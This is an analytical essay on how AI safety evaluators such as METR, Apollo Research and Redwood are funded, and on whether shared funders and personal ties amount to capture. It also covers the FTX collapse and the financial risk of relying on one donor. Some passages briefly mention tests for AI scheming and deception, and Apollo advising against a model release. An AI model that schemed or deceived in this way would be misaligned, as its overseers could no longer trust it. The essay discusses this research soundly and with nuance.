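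The analyst's figures imply about $19 million for evaluations and $9 million for other safety work, which received about $45 million in 2022. If the database was missing $5 million of other safety grants, the share for evaluations falls from 68% to 58%, and the drop in other safety funding since 2022 is 69% instead of 80%. The missing money could also have been for evaluations. The 2023 call alone came to $25 million, more than the analyst counted for all evaluations, and using that figure raises the share to 74%. The exact numbers are unreliable, but the shift towards evaluations is too large for these errors to explain.

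It's less clear whether the shift lasted. The 2024 figures include the peak of spending from one call that closed in July. In 2025, Open Philanthropy ran a call for technical safety research alongside the one for evaluations. That October, Coefficient Giving admitted it had been slow to shift towards technical safety research.

Evaluation funding kept growing too. Coefficient Giving's 2026 grants to Epoch AI alone are larger than the analyst's total for all evaluation funding in 2024, though the grants may cover several years and some of the money pays for data on AI trends rather than tests. Without a similar count of the other grants, these figures can't show whether evaluations still get most of the technical safety money.

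Giving evaluations a large share of funding is a choice with drawbacks. The analyst worried that the world might end up understanding very well when dangerous AI arrives but have no better way of making it safe. Open Philanthropy replied that clear evidence of what models can do might persuade people to pay for safeguards. Both could be right, and the outcome depends mostly on what governments and developers do with the evaluation results.

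### What gets less attention

Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* describes philanthropy on extreme AI risks as unusually focused on technical rather than social issues. Two surveys show what this focus might leave out.

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, scored reporting on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, energy use and the working conditions of people who label data. They covered 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. A report got 0 for a subject it didn't mention and 3 if it gave enough detail for a reader to understand the test. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. The comparison probably favors the outsiders, because the researchers found the outsiders' work by searching for these subjects.

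Developers' reporting on energy and emissions also dropped significantly after the third quarter of 2023, and only 8% of their reports mentioned the people who label data and moderate content. The researchers reviewed reports from METR, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute but excluded them because they covered other subjects, such as biological risk. So the evaluators that developers give access to before release do little of this work, while university researchers, who mostly get access after release, do much more.

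In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) found fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia over ten years. Latin American governments alone have at least 234 documented algorithms. By comparison, a 2024 British government study counted 524 firms selling AI assurance in the United Kingdom.

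Some completed audits were never published. Eticas, the auditing group that published the paper, audited a Latin American government's system that scored 3.9 million children for welfare risk and found that in practice it mostly detected poverty. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but it was never released.

### Is the gap the funders' doing?

Developers' own interests explain much of the gap in their reports. One interviewee told Reuel and colleagues that companies often run evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." Another said that the environment had become a sensitive subject, so companies reported nothing to avoid looking bad. A donor to METR or Epoch AI can't have caused a company to stop publishing its energy use. More donations wouldn't fully close the gap either, because outsiders can't measure a company's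 electricity use or what it pays its data labelers without information that only the company has.

Some subjects are also hard to measure. Interviewees said that bias depends heavily on context and that toxic language is easier to define. This fits the finding that developers report most consistently on offensive and sensitive content. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because Open Philanthropy paid for difficult measurements when it wanted them. Its 2023 call accepted benchmarks with only ten or twenty tasks, tasks that cost thousands of dollars to run, and tests graded by human experts. A funder could offer equally generous terms for a good test of bias.

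According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, nobody with power over AI systems in the Global South has to check them or pay for someone else to do it. They argue that auditors would appear if someone had that duty, and that the obvious candidates for it are the development banks and foundations that finance many of the systems. Eticas, which sells audits, would benefit from such a requirement, but its record supports the argument. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned its audit of a Brazilian hospital system called Robot Laura, the only one of its three audits in the region to be published in full.

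Tests for catastrophic risk grew without much legal demand because philanthropists paid for them. This is the strongest reason to think that funders' choices matter, since it suggests that funding can make up for a lack of legal requirements. If a foundation had spent $25 million on tests of bias and discrimination in 2024, there would probably be more of those tests now, and perhaps a well-staffed organization running them before models are released.

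Open Philanthropy's focus on catastrophes doesn't make it responsible for the gap in other subjects. It didn't take the $25 million from fairness research. Its grants may have drawn researchers away from other subjects, but nobody seems to have measured whether this happened. Foundations that already care about discrimination or labor have had the same opportunity to fund evaluators, and they are easier to blame for the shortage.

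### What METR's control over its projects leaves out

METR says its funders have no say over its projects. There's no evidence against this, and the timing supports it, because METR was already testing for dangerous abilities eight months before Open Philanthropy published its first call. But the statement covers only instructions from funders, not their decisions about which groups get to grow.

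METR received roughly $17 million through the Audacious Project, about 270 times the $63,000 that Founders Pledge gave the EvalEval Coalition, which produced the survey of social impacts. This ratio exaggerates the difference in resources, since most of the coalition's members have jobs at universities or companies. Even if both groups are completely free to choose their own projects, the public will learn far more about the subjects that METR chooses.

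The Audacious money was also for a particular project, Canary. METR and RAND designed it, but the donors could see what they were funding. METR's staff presumably know which parts of their work helped to raise another $71 million in 2026, and it would be natural for them to do more of that work.

The influence is stronger when a funder helps to start an evaluator. Apollo Research, which began with a start-up grant from Open Philanthropy, still tests models mainly for deception, and the 2025 call cited tests of scheming as useful earlier work. The founders had chosen that subject before they got the money, so Open Philanthropy influenced the work by choosing to fund them. Even if Apollo has had complete freedom since then, the original grant would still affect what it studies.

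## Does a shared worldview between funders and evaluators amount to capture?

Many funders and evaluators, including Open Philanthropy and Apollo Research, agreed about the dangers of AI before any funding began, often because they belonged to the same movement. Their close ties are well documented. Nobody has documented a case of an evaluator putting the movement ahead of the public, but the best evidence on whether this has happened would be in private drafts and emails.

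### Effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find ways to do the most good. A group of Oxford academics coined the name in 2011, according to Campos and Schiff. Its followers became known for funding malaria nets, and many later decided that preventing an AI catastrophe was just as urgent. They try to judge a gift by how much it changes what would have happened anyway. By that standard, the first team on a neglected question may add much more than the eleventh team on a popular one. AI safety was neglected in the mid-2010s, so this reasoning favored funding it.

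The movement supplied people as well as money. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that METR has hired former staff of Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours, a career-advice group linked to effective altruism.

The first people to work on AI risk mostly thought that AI's abilities would jump suddenly and that making it safe would be extremely hard. Campos and Schiff write that influence passed around 2015 to a more optimistic group, whose key figures were Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky. They expected gradual progress and wanted to experiment on real models. Evaluation makes much more sense on that view, because gradual progress leaves time to measure abilities and react.

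### Who worked where

| Person | Funders, evaluators and the movement | Developers and government |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began | Led OpenAI's safety team; trustee at Anthropic until April 2024; then head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute |
| Ajeya Cotra | Led Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety program in 2024; now at METR | None listed |
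| Holden Karnofsky | Co-founded Open Philanthropy; advised METR unpaid | OpenAI board member, 2017 to 2021; now at Anthropic |
| Beth Barnes | Founded METR | Previously worked for AI developers |
| Zachary Robinson | Runs the Centre for Effective Altruism | Trustee at Anthropic until January 2026 |

The organizations themselves have published much of this. METR's *Ajeya Cotra* lists her jobs at Coefficient Giving, including work on its strategy for AI grants in 2025. When someone moves from a funder to an evaluator, people may suspect that they did their future employer a favor. It's hard to say what that favor would have been in this case, since METR doesn't list Coefficient Giving among its donors. The move more plausibly affected METR's outlook, because METR gained someone who had spent years helping a major funder decide which AI risks matter most.

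Christiano's roles overlapped more awkwardly. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust that helps choose the company's board as independent. But Anthropic picked the first trustees, including Christiano, and the trustees pick their successors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trust was public by October 2023, and METR didn't finish leaving Christiano's research center until that December. For at least a few weeks, a trustee chosen by Anthropic was also the founder of the center that housed an evaluator of Anthropic's models. The overlap shows that Anthropic's overseers came from a small group of people, though both roles involved overseeing the company rather than profiting from it, unlike an auditor who owns shares in a client.

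Trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have left over potential conflicts of interest. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes Anthropic's explanation that Jason Matheny of RAND stepped down in December 2023 because RAND's policy work might conflict with the role. Christiano left the following April to join the government.

Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Center* lists both of its grants to Christiano's center as general support. The larger grant, $1.25 million over two years from November 2022, covered the period when METR was still part of the center, though METR says the money stayed separate.

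METR has also disclosed that it works out of Constellation, a shared research center that hosts some developers' staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have a conflict of interest, and thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under that rule.

These ties show that funders, evaluators and developers come from the same small network, and that an evaluator who criticizes Anthropic may be criticizing friends. Critics infer that the friendships soften METR's reports, or that the effective altruist movement decides the reports' conclusions. The ties make this somewhat more likely, but much the same ties would exist if everyone were honest. The Blaze cites even weaker evidence against METR, that several of its staff came from the University of Oxford, which The Blaze calls an alleged hub of effective altruist ideas.

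### Are evaluators part of a campaign for regulation?

In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that Anthropic was scaring people to shape the rules in its own favor. In the September 2026 dispute over METR, The Blaze described effective altruism as "cultish", and Bass, in his unverified account, placed METR in an "ideological monoculture" that includes the Tarbell Center, a supporter of AI journalism.

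The argument that a shared worldview amounts to capture is stronger if it doesn't assume a conspiracy. Funders who sincerely think AI is dangerous might pay for tests that look for danger, for policy groups that want governments to require those tests, and for journalists who report the results. Each grant would be reasonable. But a voter who thinks regulation is the bigger danger would hear from three groups that sound independent but have the same funders.

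The concern about capture has some basis. Leicht, who wants evaluations to succeed, writes in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that many prominent evaluators share funders with "ostensibly independent" policy groups that push for more evaluations. Coefficient Giving has a team that makes grants on US AI policy and is also the main funder of Transformer, which covers the field.

Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, concluded that Clark and Amodei weren't faking their fears. This answers Sacks, but the stronger argument for capture holds even if the fears are sincere. METR's repeated findings of low risk, most recently in its November review, are a better reply, because they would do little to help a campaign to frighten people into regulation.

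METR doesn't charge for its assessments, so a law requiring them would bring it influence but probably not fees. Apollo Research has more to gain, because it is now a company and the law would bring it customers.

### Did donors narrow the idea of harm?

AI ethics researchers study harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and many think that talk of extinction distracts from these harms. The most detailed academic study of the community that worries about extinction is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska et al., 2024). It describes this group as an "epistemic community", meaning one with shared values and shared ways of deciding what is true.

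"Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" argues that the AI safety community's web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions reinforce each other. For example, a student might join a reading group, find the forums, take a job at an AI company to reduce the risks, and keep reading the community's papers. Eventually, members of the same community advise governments. Donations helped the community grow, including large sums in 2022 from the Future Fund of FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried.

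This leads to a criticism of how evaluators use the word "safe". In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider defining AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, but find that this doesn't fit how people in the field talk about their work. If a government asks whether a model is safe, it will probably hear about bioweapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, because donors paid for those tests. It won't hear about someone who lost welfare payments because of a faulty algorithm, and most people listening won't notice the omission.

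Money clearly helped spread this idea of safety. Open Philanthropy had made $330 million in grants on AI risk by 2023, and Campos and Schiff write that the grants let the funder express its "strategic preferences and ideology" through many channels.

But donors didn't invent the idea. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces it to thinkers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's institute began working on the dangers in 2005, about eleven years before Open Philanthropy's AI program began. Ahmed and colleagues describe how the community sustains itself, but their account can't show how people would think about AI harms without the donations.

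METR is also open about its narrow scope, describing its subject as whether developers of the most advanced AI are "on track to lose control of them". Readers can easily mistake its verdict on that question for a judgment that an AI system is safe overall.

A narrow community may also get its answers wrong. Transformer quotes researchers who compare current studies of scheming AI with the ape-language research of 50 years ago, when scientists who wanted apes to talk read too much into what the apes did. They worry that people who already fear rogue AI will over-interpret a model's behavior in the same way. The warning applies directly to Apollo's deception tests, but it isn't evidence of how many published results are wrong.

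*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) takes up Ahmed and colleagues' concern that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation. It proposes a code that would require researchers to share their materials and disclose the results of adversarial tests, so that outsiders could challenge their claims. The code would help to catch a wrong answer about scheming, but it wouldn't help with discrimination if nobody had funded research on it.

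### Do evaluators make dangerous development look acceptable?

The harshest critics of evaluation include some of the people most afraid of AI. They think that a company building something that might kill everyone should have to prove that it won't. They argue that evaluators reverse this burden of proof, because development goes ahead unless an outsider can show that a particular model is dangerous. The company can advertise an evaluation that finds nothing, and it can usually release the model even if the evaluation finds something alarming.

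Leicht similarly argues that each time companies ignore an alarming result about a model, people learn to ignore the next one. If the model then causes no harm, opponents of regulation can say that the evaluators were wrong before.

METR helped build this system by prototyping a way for developers to increase their safeguards as their models become more capable. Many developers adopted policies based on it. To someone who wants development to stop, METR helped the companies give themselves permission to continue. According to Albergotti, the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira has accused Anthropic of "tractability washing", or making an uncontrollable problem look manageable. The accusation would apply to evaluators too.

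Donors matter here because they choose whether to fund measuring models or campaigning to stop them. Campos and Schiff compare friendships between AI safety funders and AI executives to environmental activists being close friends with oil executives. They suggest such ties may make it harder to fund anything too hostile to the industry.

Evaluators sometimes advise against a release, as Apollo did with an early version of Claude Opus 4. A law restricting dangerous models would also need tests to identify them, which evaluators are developing. The critics' case depends on whether the same people and money would otherwise have won a binding law, and nobody can know that. Effective altruists face the same problem in judging Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Some think it sped up dangerous AI, while others reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere.

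### They can't all be right

Sacks's allies think evaluators exaggerate the danger and so bring on regulation, while people who fear extinction think evaluators make the danger look manageable and so delay regulation. At least one side must be wrong about the overall effect. AI ethics researchers often agree with Sacks that fears of extinction are overblown, but they want more attention to the harms companies already cause, which is not his goal.

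Because the critics contradict each other, their number doesn't show that evaluators are biased. The contradiction doesn't show that evaluators are neutral either, since an organization can draw criticism from all sides by being wrong. The charges are also partly compatible. The same report could frighten newspaper readers with a headline, reassure an official about a particular model, and leave out discrimination. The critics all agree, correctly, that a small, closely connected group made important choices about AI without asking anyone else.

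### Selection, influence and capture

Funders and evaluators could come to agree in different ways. In **selection**, funders back people who already agree with them. In **influence**, people change their views or plans to suit funders. In **capture**, an evaluator gives up its duties to the public for the sake of the group.

A funder's choice of grantees can make a field look unanimous without changing anyone's mind. Imagine twenty small research groups, eight of which think catastrophe is the main danger from AI. A funder supports six of the eight. Five years later, those six have full-time staff and the other fourteen are still side projects. All the professional groups think catastrophe is the main danger, compared with 40% of the original twenty. A politician would be wrong to treat their agreement as six independent opinions, even if all six are honest.

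One way to tell selection from influence is to compare a group's plans before its grant with its work afterwards. Apollo's early interest in deception and METR's early tests for dangerous abilities point to selection. Rejected applicants would make a good comparison group. If they drifted towards the funder's views as much as grantees did, the money probably wasn't the cause. You could also check whether grantees change direction soon after their funder does, for example after one of Open Philanthropy's calls for proposals.

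*A genealogy of AI safety*, a data analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that researchers don't simply follow grants. Interpretability, the study of how models reach their answers, got about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. This evidence is weakened by the fact that developers do much of this research themselves, and their salaries wouldn't appear as grants. In AI governance, the money came before the publications, which could mean that researchers followed it or just that papers take time. The analysis also found that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023. That would reduce donors' power over the field as a whole, but it makes little difference to an evaluator like Epoch AI that still gets most of its money from one donor.

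Capture is harder to identify because no law sets out a nonprofit evaluator's duties, so the fairest standard is what the evaluator has promised. METR promises evidence that will help "the public, governments, and companies" make informed decisions, and calls accurate and impartial assessments its highest priority. It would break those promises if it buried a result, softened a draft to protect a friend, or held an unpopular company to a stricter standard.

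Published reports can show capture only indirectly. The best evidence would be drafts, emails and records of conversations with donors. It would also help to know who can block a report. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they wrote for METR, that Anthropic had the right to veto the review and redact any part of it. Anthropic held this right as the developer, not as a donor. They say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

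A captured evaluator would be most tempted to hide findings that undercut the worldview it shares with its funders. For people who think AI may soon be catastrophic, those would be findings that AI is weaker or safer than they feared. METR's verdicts of low risk and Coefficient Giving's support for skeptical research on AI agents both count against capture, though we can't see findings that evaluators chose not to publish.

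### What the defenders say

The simplest defense against the charge of capture is that the field is small. AI safety researchers worked almost alone for close to a decade, so those with experience probably all know each other. Transformer notes that academics also tend to date each other, and that its sources generally think people in AI safety handle these tensions in good faith.

Expertise is scarce too. Someone who has never worked near an advanced model will struggle to find what a developer has missed, and many people with the right skills learned them at a developer. This is a good reason to hire former OpenAI staff but a weaker reason to let them review the work of close friends, since METR could assign someone else if it had enough people.

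Defenders also point out that evaluators publish their methods and data, so readers don't have to trust them. This works well for an open benchmark but less well when the developer has removed the best evidence, as Anthropic did in November. Much AI safety research also skips peer review, partly because the process is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which in this field is "like three years in the rest of the world."

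People in the movement also disagree about the danger. In *lukeprog's Quick takes*, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker wrote that the organization had "no single institutional view" on it. He has believed since 2010 that building superintelligence under anything like current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone. Others in the movement are much more hopeful and want to use AI to automate safety research. People in the movement also disagree about whether Anthropic has made the world safer. These are serious disagreements about what to do, but almost everyone involved accepts that advanced AI might be catastrophic, so someone who doubts that has little reason to feel represented.

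### The cost of looking captured

Even a sound warning is less useful if people suspect the evaluator would have given it had the model been safe. Suppose an official thinks a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and an honest evaluator would raise the alarm about 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If that evaluator raises the alarm, the official should increase the estimate to 47%.

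If the official instead thinks there is an even chance that the evaluator belongs to a movement that raises the alarm about everything, the same warning should raise the official's estimate only to 15%. The warning loses most of its value as evidence, even though the evaluator has done nothing wrong and its test is as good as before.

Suspicion of bias also makes reassurance less informative. An all-clear from an evaluator known to be honest would lower the estimate from 10% to about 2%. If there is a 50% chance that the evaluator reassures everyone to protect its friends in the industry, an all-clear would lower it only to about 7%. METR faces both suspicions, from different people.

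Leicht calls the shared funding of evaluators and policy groups "readily available and very effective political ammunition" for opponents. His example is Dan Hendrycks, a safety advocate who helped draft California's AI bill SB 1047 and was also involved in Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. The conflict of interest was eventually resolved, but Leicht thinks the bill had already lost a lot of support because of it.

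Leicht would prefer evaluators to be ordinary businesses with less of a mission, while governments and other groups decide which tests to order. That would make the accusation of capture harder to sustain. But he also credits safety-focused donors with paying for tests of future dangers that commercial customers wouldn't buy, so the change would work only if someone else paid for those tests.

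## What happens to an evaluator when a major funder stops paying?

An evaluator that loses its largest funder can live on its savings for a while. How long depends on its annual budget (B), its reserves (R) and the departing funder's share of its income (s). If it keeps spending at the same rate and everyone else keeps giving, it has to take sB dollars out of its savings each year. The savings therefore last

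R / (sB) years.

An evaluator that takes in and spends $10 million a year and has $5 million saved would run out of money in about 6 months if it lost a funder that supplied 95% of its income. If the funder supplied 30%, the savings would last 20 months. If finding a replacement takes a year, the evaluator needs $9.5 million in savings in the first case and $3 million in the second.

Halving the budget would stretch the 6 months to 13, and an evaluator that lost 30% of its income could carry on indefinitely by cutting its spending by 30%. But most of the spending is on people. Apart Research, a small AI safety group, once appealed for $954,800 to cover about 12 months, and nearly three-quarters of that was pay for the equivalent of eight full-time staff. According to *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding?*, the group had 21 days to raise the money and warned that it might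 otherwise shut down or shrink drastically.

METR spent $8.2 million in 2024 and ended the year with $5.4 million in net assets, according to ProPublica. If every donor had stopped giving, METR would have lasted about eight months at that rate of spending. The $71 million in commitments it raised in 2026 should last much longer if the donors pay.

### The FTX collapse

The biggest case of a donor ceasing to pay was the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Its Future Fund, which supported work on humanity's long-term prospects, launched in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly $1 billion. It had made about $100 million in grants when it shut down in November, according to EA Forum's *Future Fund*. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that the collapse removed about $32 million a year in AI safety grants, but it gives no source, and the fund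 lasted only nine months.

The FTX Future Fund's whole team resigned the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. They wrote in an open letter that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor" (Fortune, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, 2022). Redwood Research reportedly lost $6.6 million that the fund had promised, about six months of its spending at the time.

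The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which then housed the team that became METR, had already received its $1.25 million FTX grant. It decided that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors and set it aside. ARC called this a "particularly straightforward decision" in *Funding from FTX* (2022) because it hadn't spent most of the grant and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. It thought the decision was harder for groups that had already spent the money, especially on projects they wouldn't otherwise have started. By 2024, ARC had returned the grant, minus legal and administrative costs.

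Groups that wanted to keep their grants couldn't be sure they would be allowed to. When a company goes bankrupt, its estate can try to recover payments the company made beforehand, which lawyers call a clawback. Payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy are the easiest to recover. US federal law also covers money an insolvent company gave away in the previous two years without getting fair value in return, and some state laws cover about four years. A charity can't easily argue that it gave fair value for a donation. The Future Fund was so new that all its grants fell within the federal two-year period.

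The Aceso Under Glass blogger had a grant to find or train research analysts and waited for the FTX estate to ask for the money back (*FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*). Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, paid the estate $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation. ProPublica had received $1.6 million of a three-year, $5 million grant from the Bankman-Fried family foundation. It gave up the rest and agreed in 2023 to return what it had received, according to ProPublica (2022).

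A clawback takes away savings just when the evaluator needs them. Suppose the evaluator with the $10 million budget got half its income from the bankrupt funder and also has to return $2 million. Its savings fall from $5 million to $3 million and last about 7 months instead of 12.

FTX was also an equity-linked donor. It invested $500 million in Anthropic and owned about 8% of the company. The stake didn't help the Future Fund's grantees, because the shares belonged to the bankrupt business and creditors get paid before charities. The estate sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. Even if later funding rounds had diluted the stake to 2%, it would have been worth about $30 billion at Anthropic's stock-market debut.

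Open Philanthropy filled at least some of the gap. In the month FTX collapsed, it recommended a two-year grant of $1.25 million to the Alignment Research Center, the same amount the center was giving up. Its description of the grant doesn't mention FTX, so the match could be a coincidence. In 2023 it also gave Redwood and Redwood's shared office space more than Redwood had lost.

When one of two large funders disappears, the other becomes more dominant even if it gives no more than before. If a field gets $60 million from one funder, $30 million from another and $10 million from everyone else, losing the second funder raises the largest funder's share from 60% to 86%. The failed funder's grantees also all start looking for money at once, so it is too optimistic to assume, as the formula does, that an evaluator's other income holds steady.

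### Did Redwood Research lose its funding?

Redwood's revenue fell from about $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* opens with these figures as a sign that independent AI safety research is fragile, though it acknowledges that a grant cycle may simply have ended. The figures match the tax returns summarized in ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, but they look different alongside those for earlier years.

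| Year | Contributions recorded | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $13.90M | $2.34M | $11.56M |
| 2022 | $11.97M | $12.76M | $10.85M |
| 2023 | $9.40M | $12.59M | $8.30M |
| 2024 | $9,659 | $2.92M | $6.50M |

In its first year, Redwood took in about six times what it spent. Over the four years, it averaged $8.8 million a year in recorded contributions and $7.7 million in spending.

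In August 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $10.7 million to Redwood "over 18 months". The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave another $1.27 million that year. Together, these equal the $11.97 million that Redwood recorded, so it must have recorded the whole 18-month grant in 2022. Spread evenly, the grant would have provided about $3 million in 2022, $7.1 million in 2023 and $0.6 million in 2024.

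The 2023 figure also matches the combined total of $5.3 million in general support from Open Philanthropy, $3 million that Open Philanthropy recommended for Constellation (the shared office space Redwood ran), and a $1.1 million grant listed by Longterm Wiki. If the $5.3 million was meant to cover two years from mid-2023, about $2.7 million of it was for 2024, which is close to what Redwood spent that year. Redwood's very low 2024 income therefore reflects when it recorded its grants more than when it could spend them.

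Redwood's cash and savings grew by about $430,000 in 2024, according to the balance sheet reproduced by the data site Siviq. Its other assets fell by $5.5 million, so it seems to have turned some of them into cash. Its year-end reserves would cover 2.2 years of spending at the 2024 rate, or 2.9 years if that spending excludes a one-time transfer of $679,955 in money and office improvements to Constellation, which had become a separate nonprofit.

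Redwood's expenses fell by 77% in 2024, and it had only six employees that year. Some of this shrinkage happened because Constellation split off and took its costs and income with it. Lucidodata's *Constellation Research Center Inc* lists Constellation's revenue as $6 million in 2023 and $12.6 million in 2024. The two organizations' combined revenue fell by about a fifth in 2024, while Redwood's alone fell by 99.8%. But several of Redwood's technical staff had also left during 2023, so the accounting and the split don't explain all of the shrinkage.

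There's no sign that Open Philanthropy had turned against Redwood. In October 2025, Coefficient Giving described Redwood's line of work as among the most promising for reducing the risk of catastrophe. A funder has little reason to give more money to a group with over two years of savings. Open Philanthropy was well placed to know about those savings, because Holden Karnofsky was Redwood's treasurer in 2021 and 2022 and Ajeya Cotra was on its board until August 2024.

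Redwood still depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, whose grants made up about 80% of the contributions it recorded from 2021 to 2024. Its large savings made it safer than that share suggests, but most of those savings also came from Open Philanthropy.

### When a rich funder changes its mind

A funder can also stop paying while it still has plenty of money. Good Ventures withdrew from several causes in 2024, including the welfare of wild animals and farmed invertebrates such as shrimp. Open Philanthropy's staff still thought some of the work it turned down was worth supporting and recommended it to other donors, who declined most of the recommendations.

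The withdrawals don't seem to have hurt evaluators. Open Philanthropy more than doubled its general support for Epoch AI between April 2024 and April 2025, and it kept awarding benchmark grants until July 2024. But the withdrawals show that Moskovitz and Tuna can end support for an entire cause, whatever the merits of a particular grantee, and evaluators were lucky that the two still wanted to fund AI safety.

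The Center for AI Safety, which does research and advocacy on catastrophic AI risks and has built benchmarks, is the nearest example of a similar organization losing Open Philanthropy as a funder. Open Philanthropy had supplied nearly half of the center's operating revenue in 2022 and 2023, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. In October 2023, it recommended a final grant of $1,866,559, which it expected to provide about a year of operating support (Open Philanthropy, *Center for AI Safety Exit Grant*, 2023). The center is still operating.

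An exit grant like this makes a big difference to an evaluator with one dominant funder. In the earlier example, a year's notice would give the evaluator with a 95% top-funder share about 18 months instead of 6. FTX's grantees got no notice at all. Funders have no duty to offer exit grants, and evaluators can't plan on getting them.

Some groups replace the money quickly. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, stopped receiving money through Open Philanthropy and then raised more than $1.1 million in a month. Many of Lightcone's potential donors used its website, an advantage most evaluators lack.

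### Income that follows the AI market

If AI shares crashed, donors whose giving depends on share prices, such as Tallinn and the charity of Moskovitz and Tuna, would have less to give. Several evaluators could then face cuts at the same time for a reason unrelated to their work.

In 2022, a fall in technology stocks led Open Philanthropy to cut its planned giving that year to GiveWell's recommended charities, which work mostly in global health, from $500 million to $350 million. It still recommended Redwood's $10.7 million grant that August, so a fall in a funder's wealth doesn't necessarily reduce funding for every grantee. Good Ventures also has other assets, so an evaluator funded mainly by someone with a single large AI holding would be more exposed to a fall in share prices.

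Epoch AI's savings could fall at the same time as its donations, because it invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks within a diversified portfolio. Epoch AI argues that any gains would increase its capacity "in scenarios when our work matters most." If AI advances faster than investors expect, the shares should rise just as governments and the public need more information about AI. An evaluator with ordinary savings would not have these gains to help it compete for staff with much richer AI companies.

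A fall in AI share prices could reduce both an evaluator's grants and its savings. Suppose an evaluator has a $10 million annual budget, $5 million in savings and a funder who supplies 95% of its income. If a crash makes the funder cut its grants in half, the evaluator is short $4.75 million a year. Savings held in cash would cover that gap for about 12.6 months. If half of the savings were in AI shares that lost 60% of their value, the remaining $3.5 million would cover it for about 9 months.

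Epoch AI's income from fees might drop too, because its clients include AI developers and investment firms. An investor who loses interest in AI has less reason to buy research on it.

Some crashes would reduce the need for evaluators, since developers would have less money to build dangerous models. But a serious accident involving an AI model could also cause share prices to fall, and that would be the worst time for evaluators to lay people off. Existing models would also stay in use, whatever their developers were worth.

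Epoch AI discloses on its funding page that it owns shares, which few donors do. It doesn't say which shares it owns or how much of its savings they make up, so readers can't calculate its exposure.

### Is it safer to have many funders?

An evaluator with more funders is more likely to lose some of its funding, but much less likely to lose all of it. Suppose each funder has a 10% chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others. An evaluator with one funder has a 10% chance of losing all its funding. An evaluator with five equal funders has a 41% chance of losing at least one, but only a 0.001% chance of losing all five. On average, both lose a tenth of their income each year. Most organizations can manage losing a fifth of their income, but not all of it.

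The five funders' decisions wouldn't really be independent, though. If all five own shares in AI developers, a crash in those shares could affect them all. If they all follow the same adviser, one change of advice could also lead them all to leave.

Research on nonprofit finance gives only modest support to diversifying income. Hung and Hager's 2019 meta-analysis of 40 studies found a small but statistically significant association between more diversified revenue and better financial health. Another meta-analysis published that year, by Lu, Lin and Wang, also found small effects.

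Concentration can even help an organization grow. In 2014, Chikoto and Neely found that nonprofits with more concentrated revenue tended to increase their income more over time. In 2007, Foster and Fine looked at the 144 American nonprofits founded since 1970 that had reached $50 million in annual revenue. Most had raised the bulk of their money from a single type of funder, such as government. Learning how to apply and report to each type of funder takes time, so an organization that concentrates on one can get good at it. Foster and Fine studied only successes, so their work can't show how many nonprofits relied on one type of funder and failed.

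These findings are hard to apply to evaluators because the research usually measures concentration by type of income, such as donations, fees, government money and investments. METR got nearly all of its 2024 revenue from contributions, so it would count as almost completely concentrated even if it had a thousand equal donors. An evaluator with one big donor and some consulting work would look more diversified. The studies therefore provide little evidence about whether having ten foundation funders is safer than having one.

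Maintaining a broad base of donors also takes a lot of work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) works on the dangers of advanced AI but doesn't evaluate developers' models. About 350 people and organizations gave about $1.8 million to its 2025 fundraiser, an average of roughly $5,150 each, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). More than two-thirds of that came on or after December 25. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million in matching money, so a single funder still supplied 47% of the total.

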